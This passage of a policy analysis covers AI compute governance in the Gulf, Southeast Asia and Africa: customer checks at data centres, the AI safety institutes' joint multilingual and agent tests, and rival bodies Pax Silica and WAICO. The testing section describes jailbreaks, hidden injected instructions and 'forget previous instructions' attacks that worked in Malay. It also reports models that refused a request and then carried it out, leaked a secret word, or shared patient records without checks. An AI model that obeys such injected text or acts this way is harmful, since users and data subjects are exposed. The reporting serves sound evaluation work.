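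**Summary reports.** Operators could report how many chips they rent to customers from each country, without naming the customers. Washington could then see how much compute in Johor serves Chinese companies, but not whether one customer rents a little from each of ten operators. If the reports also listed company registration numbers, a regulator could add up the ten orders. In most countries these numbers are not personal data, so listing them would give up very little privacy.

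Under mutual recognition, two governments would accept each other's customer checks as good enough. Banking has a precedent for common standards. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards for banks, which members write into their own laws, and it publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. A compute version would need governments to agree on both how to identify customers and whom to refuse, and agreement on whom to refuse is unlikely. The American test is based on Chinese ownership, while Malaysia has said that Chinese companies must remain free to invest there. The two countries could recognise each other's identity checks and still disagree about which customers to refuse.

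An independent auditor could read the customer records in the country where they are held and tell a foreign regulator only whether the operator passed. The auditor could also examine a customer's encrypted work with the customer's permission. But if the operator chooses and pays the auditor, it has some influence over the verdict, and advance notice of visits gives it time to fix or hide problems.

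Keeping records locally and reporting by registration number looks the most achievable option, because neither government would have to accept the other's view of China. Audits could then cover the few cases that depend on what the customer is doing.

### What Malaysia and G42 are doing

Malaysia is considering its own law that would let the government monitor data centres, including their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report from 12 November. Companies applying to build a data centre would have to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many GPUs they will bring in. Johari, the trade minister, said Malaysia had to make sure that restricted chips entered the country for domestic use, not re-export.

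The plan would fill a gap that Johari had just run into. When journalists asked about Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, he said he could not see which law would let the government investigate a company that bought GPUs for its own data centres. With a register of chips, officials could at least compare the number a company had declared with the number in its data centres.

As Johari described it, the law would serve Malaysia's purpose but only part of America's. It would help against smuggling by recording how many chips should be at each site. It would also help Malaysia plan its power and water supply, since a GPU count predicts future demand better than the electricity contracts that operators sign early. But his list did not include the customers who rent the chips, so the law would not reveal the remote access that the November 2026 rule targets. It would become a know-your-customer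 law if operators also had to name the ultimate parent of every large tenant.

Malaysia has reason to hesitate, because Washington could ask for a register of tenants to identify Chinese clients. But operators buying American chips already have to find out who owns these customers. A Malaysian register would give the government the same information and let it decide for itself when to share it. The reported proposal focuses on new applicants, so the 55 centres already operating would need a separate requirement.

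In the UAE, the main arrangements belong to a company, G42. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, they gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about secure and responsible use of the technology. G42 later built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical, digital and legal controls around its American chips. In 2025, Washington approved chips for G42 on the condition that it meet security and reporting requirements.

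G42's controls were designed mainly to satisfy Washington, and they helped it obtain chips. They may also benefit the Emirati state, which is close enough to the company that it can probably learn who the customers are without a new law. But G42 has published little about how it traces customers' owners or how often it refuses customers, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether its checks are stricter than those of an ordinary cloud company.

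Washington has since exempted the UAE from the licence requirement, which removed its most direct way to hold G42 to these promises. The November 2026 rule restores some of the pressure because its limit on compute for Chinese-owned customers applies in every country. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle will also know their own customers. At the sites G42 runs itself, American officials will depend largely on what G42 tells them.

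## What do these states contribute to the AI safety institutes?

Customer checks can show who rents chips but not what the models running on them can do, which governments leave to AI safety institutes to assess. Singapore and Kenya are the only members of the institutes' international network from the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa. Singapore has run much of the network's joint testing and, despite having very few resources, Kenya has supplied Swahili testers. The Gulf states are outside the network, though they plan far more AI computing power than Kenya will have for years.

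### How an institute gets access to a model

An institute's testers write tasks, run a model on them and mark the results. They check whether the model can do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards stop users from getting it to do so. Institutes also work on better testing methods and advise their governments.

After a model is released, an institute can pay to use it like any other customer, or download it if the weights are open. Before release, only the developer has the model, so the institute needs the developer's agreement. The developer usually keeps the weights and lets testers connect to the model on its servers. It may also turn off some safeguards for them, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The US institute signed voluntary agreements of this kind with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

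A developer has strong reasons to cooperate with its own government, which can regulate it, buy from it or block its exports. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the Fable 5 suspension. Kenya has no such power over a company in San Francisco. Its institute depends on the goodwill of both the company and the US government, whose June 2026 order would have shut out a tester in Nairobi. Singapore's October memorandum with Anthropic gives it a little more to rely on.

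Membership of the network gives an institute no right to see another member's unreleased models.

### The network drops "safety" from its name

Governments agreed to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and it began work in San Francisco on 21 November. Its founding statement (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul agreement. Germany and Italy signed it but take part only through the European Union, according to IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

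After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new purpose is narrower. Members can agree on how to measure a model's ability to write malware, for example, without agreeing on what level is acceptable.

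The network finished its first guidance document at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping records. The guidance builds on a publication from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

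The network still had the same ten members in July, and no state appears to have joined since.

### Two joint tests

The members began joint testing in November 2024 with a pilot on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. Two larger exercises followed, one on whether safeguards hold in different languages and one on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The right-hand column covers only the part of the agent test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

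| | Language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
| Languages | English and nine others, including Swahili and Malay | English and eight others, including Swahili but not Malay |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools per language |
| Average share of safe results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |

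*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language test, which used prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Singapore ran them all and had a third AI model mark the answers. Native speakers then checked its marks. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest.

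The agent test in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks, of three kinds. Some were openly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent came across contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

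The lower scores in the agent test suggest that models are less safe when they act than when they talk, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. The agent scores also combine safety with competence, because an agent failed if it did not complete a harmless task. This happened in about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English. Korea's testers therefore recommended reporting refusals separately.

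### What Swahili and Malay testers found

Testing in Malay revealed safeguard failures that an English test would not have caught. Telling a model to forget its previous instructions worked notably often. In several cases the model warned that a request was harmful, or refused it, and then carried it out anyway. Its answers sometimes drifted into Indonesian or English.

The Malay tests also showed how easily a translation can spoil a test. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy", so the request sounded innocent. An institute without Malay speakers could have wrongly recorded the model's answer as a safeguard failure.

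In Swahili, at least one of the two models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. The gap between the models reached 31 percentage points in some categories, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between them would have had good reason to want the Swahili scores. One model's answer contained both a promise not to reveal a secret word and the word itself.

The agent test raised further concerns for Kenyan officials. The smaller model refused none of 29 malicious requests for sensitive information in Swahili, and it answered in Swahili only 74 per cent of the time. The larger model complied with a request to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

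Swahili speakers' most important contribution may be marking. In the agent test, two AI models also judged the results, and they disagreed with Kenya's human markers on about 40 per cent of the Swahili tasks, compared with roughly half that for Korean. An institute that relied on automatic marking would therefore get a much less reliable picture of Swahili than of Korean.

The evidence that models are less safe in Swahili overall is weaker. The two agents together passed 35 per cent of the Swahili tasks, compared with about 40 per cent in English. The gap is about 15 results out of 312, from a single run in each language, and a second run could change it considerably. On 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, the stronger model passed all 13 in Swahili according to Kenya's markers, but only 31 per cent in English according to Japan's. The model may have been safer in Swahili on these tasks,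 or the two countries' markers may have applied different standards. In the language test, models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages, so English is not always the safest.

### What the results changed

The clearest effect was on the test that followed the language test. The institutes used two AI judges instead of one, translated the instructions given to the models, and stopped showing the AI verdicts to human markers, who might have copied them. They also began recording whether a model's answers were in the right language and made sense.

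There is no public sign that a developer changed a model because of these results. The institutes did not publish which scores belonged to which model, so a hospital in Mombasa can't use the scores to choose a supplier. Gemma 2 and Mistral Large date from 2024 and were well behind the frontier when the results appeared in 2026. The joint tests have so far improved the methods for testing frontier models in these languages, as the institutes intended, but have provided little information about current frontier models.

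### Singapore's laboratory

Singapore contributes more to the network than any other state in the three regions. For both tests, its institute adapted the questions, ran the models on an open-source testing toolkit called Moonshot, wrote the marking guides and led the analysis. It is based on a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, so it had technical staff from the start.

Singapore also tests outside the network. Singapore AISI reports that it and Korea's institute gave agents 12 realistic tasks in settings such as customer service, and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data. In 2026 Singapore organised a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. IMDA (2026), the Singapore government's media and technology agency, lists partners including bodies from Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia and India, and the Chinese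 organisation Concordia AI. Singapore therefore brings in languages and institutions not represented in the network. IMDA's early observations suggest that attackers may find it easier to get round safeguards in some languages, and it planned to publish detailed findings later in the year.

### Kenya's small team

Kenya's institute is much smaller than its role in the network suggests. Its staff numbers and budget do not seem to be public, but the contributor lists for the two tests give a rough idea of its size. Both lists appear to include the same four Kenyans, compared with about a dozen people from Singapore. Kenya took part in the network's launch through its Special Envoy on Technology, Philip Thigo, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

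Those four people checked the Swahili translations, marked the answers and wrote ten fraud tasks involving phishing and impersonation. These were the only tasks in the agent test that an institute wrote from scratch. The others came from existing public collections.

Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, calls the country's diplomacy a "masterclass" and a model for the rest of Africa. The praise is fair, because Kenya won a seat that no other African state has. But a laboratory costs more than a seat, and most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies (International Science Council, 2026), so Kenya may struggle to expand its testing without outside help. The Kenyan testers themselves recommended investing in more markers who are fluent in Swahili.

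### ASEAN's network and the UAE's laboratory

On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to set up their own regional body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary. The network is meant to support existing ASEAN committees by pooling expertise and promoting good practice, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

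Malaysia's digital minister announced in January 2026 that the ASEAN AI safety network's secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026)). The US-ASEAN Business Council had expected a launch that year, but as of early December there appear to be no reports that the secretariat has started work. The network could help most by sharing Singapore's methods with countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam, whose main languages the two joint tests did not cover.

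The UAE has a testing body but no seat in the international network. In May 2026 its Cyber Security Council, the American company Cisco and the firm Open Innovation AI announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab, which will test and certify models, agents and applications for government and business (Open Innovation AI (2026)). A government school in Dubai has also proposed a full AI safety institute, and lists among the UAE's advantages its position as a trusted partner of competing AI powers. The US government, which pressed the UAE to cut its AI ties with China, may not see that position as an advantage. With no Gulf state taking part, the network has not tested Arabic in either of its exercises.

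### Does owning compute and data make a better tester?

Some argue that states with their own chips and local data can test models better and so strengthen the network. The joint tests support this only in part, because they needed very little compute. In the language test, 699 prompts in ten languages on two models produced about 14,000 answers. If each answer had 500 tokens and each model about 27 billion weights, like Gemma 2, the whole test took roughly

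14,000 × 500 × 2 × (2.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations.

One Nvidia H100 could do that in about six minutes at top speed, or in about two hours at 5 per cent of top speed. Kenya could rent that much compute for a few dollars.

More chips would still help an institute repeat its tests. Both exercises relied mostly on single runs, which their authors list as a weakness. An institute with its own machines can also test an open-weight model without showing the developer its questions. It can't do this with a private frontier model, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the questions have to be sent there. Chips in Riyadh or Johor are therefore least useful for testing private frontier models, which worry safety researchers most.

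The institutes needed local knowledge more than local data. None of the fraud tasks required a real bank record, but they did require someone who knew how Kenyan fraudsters write to their victims. This advantage is limited, because rich countries have speakers of many languages. Canada's institute tested Cantonese and Australia's tested Mandarin. Kenya's contribution was still hard to replace, since its testers knew local services as well as the language. But a state can't assume that the network will need it just because few members speak its language.

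### Do institutes become promoters of national AI?

Sovereignty could instead lead institutes to promote national AI and keep test data at home. There is some evidence of the first. Malaysia's digital ministry presented the ASEAN safety network as one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables", according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). Kenya's Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, which represents the country in the international network of institutes, also works to attract technology investment, according to its *TechPlomacy* (2026). An official seeking investment from a cloud company may not want to publish a damaging test of its model.

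But the United States has stated its national purpose most plainly. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, so states that feel dependent are not the only ones promoting their interests. It is too early to know whether this promotion distorts results, because the language test covered only a French and an American model. A better check would be whether Singapore's institute publishes bad results for SEA-LION, the national model, as readily as for a foreign one.

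The evidence that sovereignty makes test data harder to share is even weaker. The institutes put the language test's questions in a public online repository, and the agent test used simulated tools and invented people, so the tests contained little personal data for a localisation law to cover. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore is also pressing for easier data flows in the region. At the United Nations in September, Singapore called for common testing standards.

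Security is the bigger obstacle to sharing. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about how they test, but it would withhold test questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, along with detailed jailbreak methods. Publishing these could help an attacker. A developer might also train a model on the published questions, deliberately or not, and the model would then score well without being any safer. Members with the strictest security will probably share the most sensitive tests only with each other, and a small institute like Kenya's may never see them, regardless of its country's data laws.

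## Do rival international bodies split these states into blocs?

The Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa seem much less divided into American and Chinese camps than their memberships in international bodies suggest. Four states from these regions have joined Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains, and 21 have signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads. None has joined both. Yet several WAICO members still build their data centres around American chips, and Singapore is on the list of countries in the November 2026 rule even though it belongs to Pax Silica.

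### What Pax Silica's members promise

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. They signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a statement of principles with no legal force, in which governments undertake to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". In return, they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not guarantee any member a fixed number of chips or set penalties for doing too little.

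Qatar and the UAE joined early in 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that ten more partners joined at a summit in June, bringing the total to 24. ITIF counted 25 by August, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), published in September, still gave 24.

At the same summit, 35 governments signed a broader text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually known as the AI Opportunity Statement. The signatories support light regulation, easier cross-border investment and wider access to compute, and they plan to explore exporting AI technology together. A state can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica. Bahrain did so, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

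The commitments became more specific on 15 November, when ten members, including Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying what members should protect, covering technologies whose theft would give a hostile state military or economic power over members, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems. The signatories also want stronger enforcement of their national rules and propose five working groups, including one on security. The Philippines, a Pax Silica member, did not sign.

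Pax Silica has little money so far. In March the US State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, less than 1 per cent of the budget for Stargate UAE. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The first project is a cargo-checking system for Panama's ports, worth up to $50 million. By 17 November the outlet had not confirmed that anyone had won the contract.

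In February 2026 the UAE's G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, and presented it as a model for other Pax Silica members. The system would rely on cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits. If it worked, it would fill part of the gap left when Washington dropped its licence requirement for the UAE, though G42 would be supplying evidence about itself.

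### What WAICO's members promise

WAICO is based on an intergovernmental agreement, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had signed by the end of the month. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European standards office in China, lists all 37. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, when the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). The ministry said China was taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that many other signatories probably had not yet ratified.

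WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its three priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI. Any state can join. Published accounts of the agreement mention no duty to restrict exports, test models or adopt Chinese standards.

WAICO therefore has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica but asks less of its members. A government can join WAICO without changing any domestic rules. SESEC leaves open whether this openness will allow real variety or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. The matching service is the most likely way for Chinese standards to spread, because a ministry that trains its staff on a Chinese supplier's models will tend to write its technical requirements around them.

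### Who has joined which body

The table covers the six Gulf monarchies, the 11 members of ASEAN and the 54 African states. Its list of 24 Pax Silica signatories combines those named by Tanner and colleagues with those named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Its 37 WAICO signatories come from SESEC's list.

| Region | Pax Silica | WAICO | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
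| Gulf | Qatar, UAE | Oman | Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| Southeast Asia | Philippines, Singapore | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Thailand, Timor-Leste |
| Africa | None | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | The other 41, including Egypt, Nigeria and Rwanda |
| **Total** | **4** | **21** | **46** |

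Indonesia was a founding member of WAICO. Brunei, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the acting head of Vietnam's embassy in Beijing signed for Vietnam. This was a low-key way to join, though it may only reflect ministers' schedules.

Kazakhstan is the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Pax Silica in June. Three weeks later, at WAICO's launch, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

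The overlap with the AI Opportunity Statement is harder to count because the published text does not name its signatories. Middle East AI News names Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE as signatories and reports that all of Pax Silica's members signed, which would add Singapore and the Philippines. These accounts do not identify about ten of the 35 signatories, so a WAICO member could be among them.

Is the lack of overlap in the three regions significant? Suppose that joining one body had no effect on joining the other. With four of the 71 states in Pax Silica and 21 in WAICO, the expected number in both would be

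4 × 21 ÷ 71 ≈ 1.2.

Finding no shared members where we would expect one is weak evidence of a split. Worldwide, 23 states (excluding the European Union) belong to Pax Silica and 37 to WAICO, out of 193 UN members. If membership in the two were unrelated, about 4.4 states (23 × 37 ÷ 193) would belong to both, but only one does. That gap is more suggestive, but it doesn't prove that governments are choosing sides. Many of Pax Silica's members are rich American allies with little use for an organisation that trains officials from developing countries.

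### The United Nations bodies

Every state in the table also belongs to the UN, which has set up two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They presented its first report in July 2026 and made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

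The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments sign nothing there and take on no duties, but they receive the panel's report and can respond to it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting where some participants saw the dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorised any session after that.

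On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The dialogue has only one session planned in that period, in May. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to finish the work.

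The United States is the harder obstacle. The Trump administration opposes working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, though it sees "potential benefits" in cooperating with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A framework that the United States did not join would not bind the country where most of the strongest models are built, even if many African and Asian governments supported it.

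### Frontier risk and access

Pax Silica and WAICO both offer their members far more on access to AI than on the dangers of frontier models. The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists frontier models as one part of a supply chain that also includes minerals and transport. The security it promises is mainly protection from dependence, unfair trade and unwanted foreign control. The San Francisco Declaration adds protection from theft and coercion. The State Department now describes the group's subject as "Super Intelligence", but the threats it describes come from hostile states acquiring the technology, not from models that could help someone build a biological weapon or that could escape human control. In the AI Opportunity Statement, governments support "secure and trusted" systems and both open and closed models, but do not commit to testing any of them.

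WAICO's founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", but testing models is not one of its three priorities. Separately, at a UN technology summit in July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and testing resources. It is too early to tell whether this effort will complement the network of AI safety institutes or compete with it.

The UN's scientific panel deals with frontier risk most directly. It reported that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also found that the divide between countries depends on infrastructure, skills and the capacity to govern AI, as well as access to the technology.

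Governments have largely asked for this emphasis on access. Among the more than 1,500 written submissions to the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that wants many members quickly therefore has good reason to offer training and equipment and to leave dangerous capabilities to specialists.

Washington and Beijing also both appeal to sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies "sovereign AI technologies" from the United States and rejects global governance. In practice, that means owning or running American systems without submitting to an international regulator. WAICO uses sovereignty to mean respect for each state's right to make its own rules. Neither kind of sovereignty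 would have kept a service running during the Fable suspension.

### The draft letter

On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would make Pax Silica exclusive. According to Brookings, the draft is addressed to the 35 governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement. It describes signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* as a commitment rather than a subscription, and says that governments that sign cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

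This is an undated draft. Reuters could not determine when or whether the department would send it, and the department declined to comment. Public accounts of the San Francisco Declaration, which came three months later, mention no such condition. The draft is good evidence that some American officials considered forcing a choice, but it does little to show that Washington has adopted the policy.

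If the department did send the letter, Kazakhstan would be the obvious target. But Brookings notes that the draft does not name China, so it could also cover joint projects unconnected to Beijing. For example, if Singapore and the Philippines wanted to share computing power with their ASEAN neighbours, seven of which belong to WAICO, an American official could call the scheme duplicative. The two governments would then have to ask Washington before cooperating with their neighbours, which would conflict with the group's promise to reduce dependence.

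In *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?*, the political analyst Bremmer (2026) calls Pax Silica good and overdue but doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between the two superpowers. Many governments already worry about relying too much on the United States and can't be sure that President Trump's policies will last.

### Camps or insurance?

Some analysts already see two camps. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*) describe Pax Silica and WAICO as competing world orders, though they think Southeast Asia still has room to manoeuvre. The Geneva Graduate Institute fears that this room is shrinking for developing countries. It counts four models of governance on offer by mid-July: the UN dialogue, WAICO, Pax Silica, and an American standards body, funded by AI companies, proposed by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis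 Hassabis.

A September report by the American think tank CSIS found that many middle powers are "joining everything". This describes the wider set of international bodies well, but the membership lists show that it is wrong about Pax Silica and WAICO taken as a pair. China has an interest in the view that states join whatever is available and commit to none of it, rather than splitting into blocs, since its foreign ministry objects to "exclusive blocs". *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports this objection and cites the CSIS report.

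Some governments keep their options open by joining bodies of different kinds, which is easier than joining two direct rivals. Kenya is the clearest example. It helped to found WAICO, belongs to the network of AI safety institutes alongside the United States and Britain, and took part in the G7 summit in France as a partner country. Togo signed the WAICO agreement and also has a seat on a UN-backed commission with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, sits on the same commission and invited a Chinese organisation to help with its AI safety testing.

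The African states may also be less partisan than the lists make them look. WAICO accepts any state that applies, while Pax Silica chooses its members and has no African government among them. If nobody offered Ethiopia or Zambia a place in Pax Silica, they did not turn Washington down by signing in Shanghai. Malaysia and Indonesia are a better test of whether states are taking sides, because Pax Silica has members in their region and wants what they have, including data-centre sites and minerals. Their absence could be a choice or the result of unfinished negotiations.

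### What membership has changed

Membership has so far had little visible effect on who gets chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and a day later the US government announced the November 2026 rule with Singapore on its list. The five listed countries are three WAICO members (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia), one Pax Silica member (Singapore) and one state in neither (Thailand). The US government evidently chose them because it saw a smuggling risk, regardless of which declarations they had signed. The UAE was exempt from the licence requirement, but it had also made separate promises to the US government about security and its ties with China. Qatar signed the same Pax Silica texts but appears to have received no such exemption.

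WAICO's members have not moved away from American technology either. Vietnam's FPT still runs its AI factory in partnership with Nvidia, and Indonesia's Indosat rents out Nvidia chips. Four months after joining WAICO, Malaysia told data-centre operators to avoid companies on an American blacklist, including a subsidiary of Alibaba. China does not seem to have punished Malaysia within the organisation, though the organisation has barely started work. In November, China's foreign ministry was still promising to get it running.

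Neither body has yet delivered much to its members. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible results beyond a training scheme with Stanford University and the Panama pilot, and warns that the initiative will lose relevance if partners see no clear benefits. It has already met political opposition in the Philippines, where tens of thousands of people have protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026). The Philippine government may therefore have trouble providing the land, even though it signed the declaration.

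Pax Silica's working group on security could change this. If its members adopted G42's tracking system, or something like it, American officials could remotely check data centres in Abu Dhabi and Doha that they now have to visit. Washington might then reasonably give those countries chips on easier terms than it gives Malaysia, and a country's choice of body would start to affect anyone buying servers there.

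## Do these states gain bargaining leverage?

A state has leverage when it can get better terms because the other side would lose something without a deal. A few of these states have used it successfully. In July 2026 the UAE won licence-free access to American AI chips, and in October Zambia signed an American health agreement after Washington dropped its demand for patient data. Zimbabwe refused similar demands and lost its American health funding. Malaysia and Indonesia promised to cooperate with American export controls and still ended up on the November 2026 list. None of the known terms in these bargains concerned the safety of frontier models.

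### Alternatives and terms

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trading partners have some power over each other because either can stop the trade. The country that a stoppage would hurt less has more power, and this depends on how much each gains from the trade and how easily it could find another partner. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe, where small countries sold much of their exports to Germany but each supplied only a small part of its imports. An Indonesian cloud company is in a similar position with Nvidia, which would lose little if the company stopped buying from it.

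Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Money, messages and technology often pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States has some of both powers over AI. It gets information from customer checks at data centres that need American chips, and the Fable suspension was an example of a cut-off. A state can therefore have a large, balanced trade with the United States and still depend on it for one component.

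John Nash's bargaining rule (1950) puts numbers on this. It starts from what each side would get if the talks failed. The total value of the deal minus these two no-deal payoffs is the joint gain, and each side gets its no-deal payoff plus a share of that gain:

host's payoff = host's no-deal payoff + share × joint gain

Suppose a deal between a host state and a chip supplier is worth 100 in total. Without it, the host would get 20 and the supplier would get 40. If they split the joint gain equally, the host receives 20 + ½ × (100 − 20 − 40) = 40. The numbers in this example and in the table are invented.

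| Situation | Host's no-deal payoff | Supplier's no-deal payoff | Joint gain | Host receives | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Host finds a better alternative | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Supplier finds a better alternative | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Supplier would also withdraw existing aid | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

In the second row, the host still signs with the same supplier, but having an alternative, perhaps a national data centre or an open-weight model, gets it 10 more. A modest sovereign project can therefore be worth its cost even if few people use it, provided the supplier believes it works.

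Nash's rule predicts an agreement whenever there is a joint gain, but governments may fail to reach one because they misjudge each other and answer to voters and courts. Equal shares are also an assumption, and a side that can wait will usually get more than half.

### What these states can bargain with

Stanford FSI lists three sources of leverage: scarce resources such as minerals and cheap energy, a market too large for suppliers to ignore, and valuable local data that a country refines itself. The three regions also have other sources of leverage.

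| Source | Who has most of it | How easily the other side can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Gulf states | Not quickly, because new power stations take years |
| Capital | Gulf states | Fairly easily while other investors want to fund AI |
| Location | Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE | Depends on the use; Johor has rivals as a data-centre site, but military bases are hard to move |
| Minerals | Congo, Zambia, Indonesia | With difficulty, because new mines take a decade or more |
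| Data | Any state with national records | Impossible to replace for tracking local disease; hardly needed to train general models |
| Market | Indonesia, Nigeria | Easily today, less so as spending grows |
| Votes | African states, with 54 in the UN | Easily, if Washington ignores UN decisions on AI |
| Chinese alternatives | All of them | Weak for chips, which China makes in small numbers; stronger for open-weight models |

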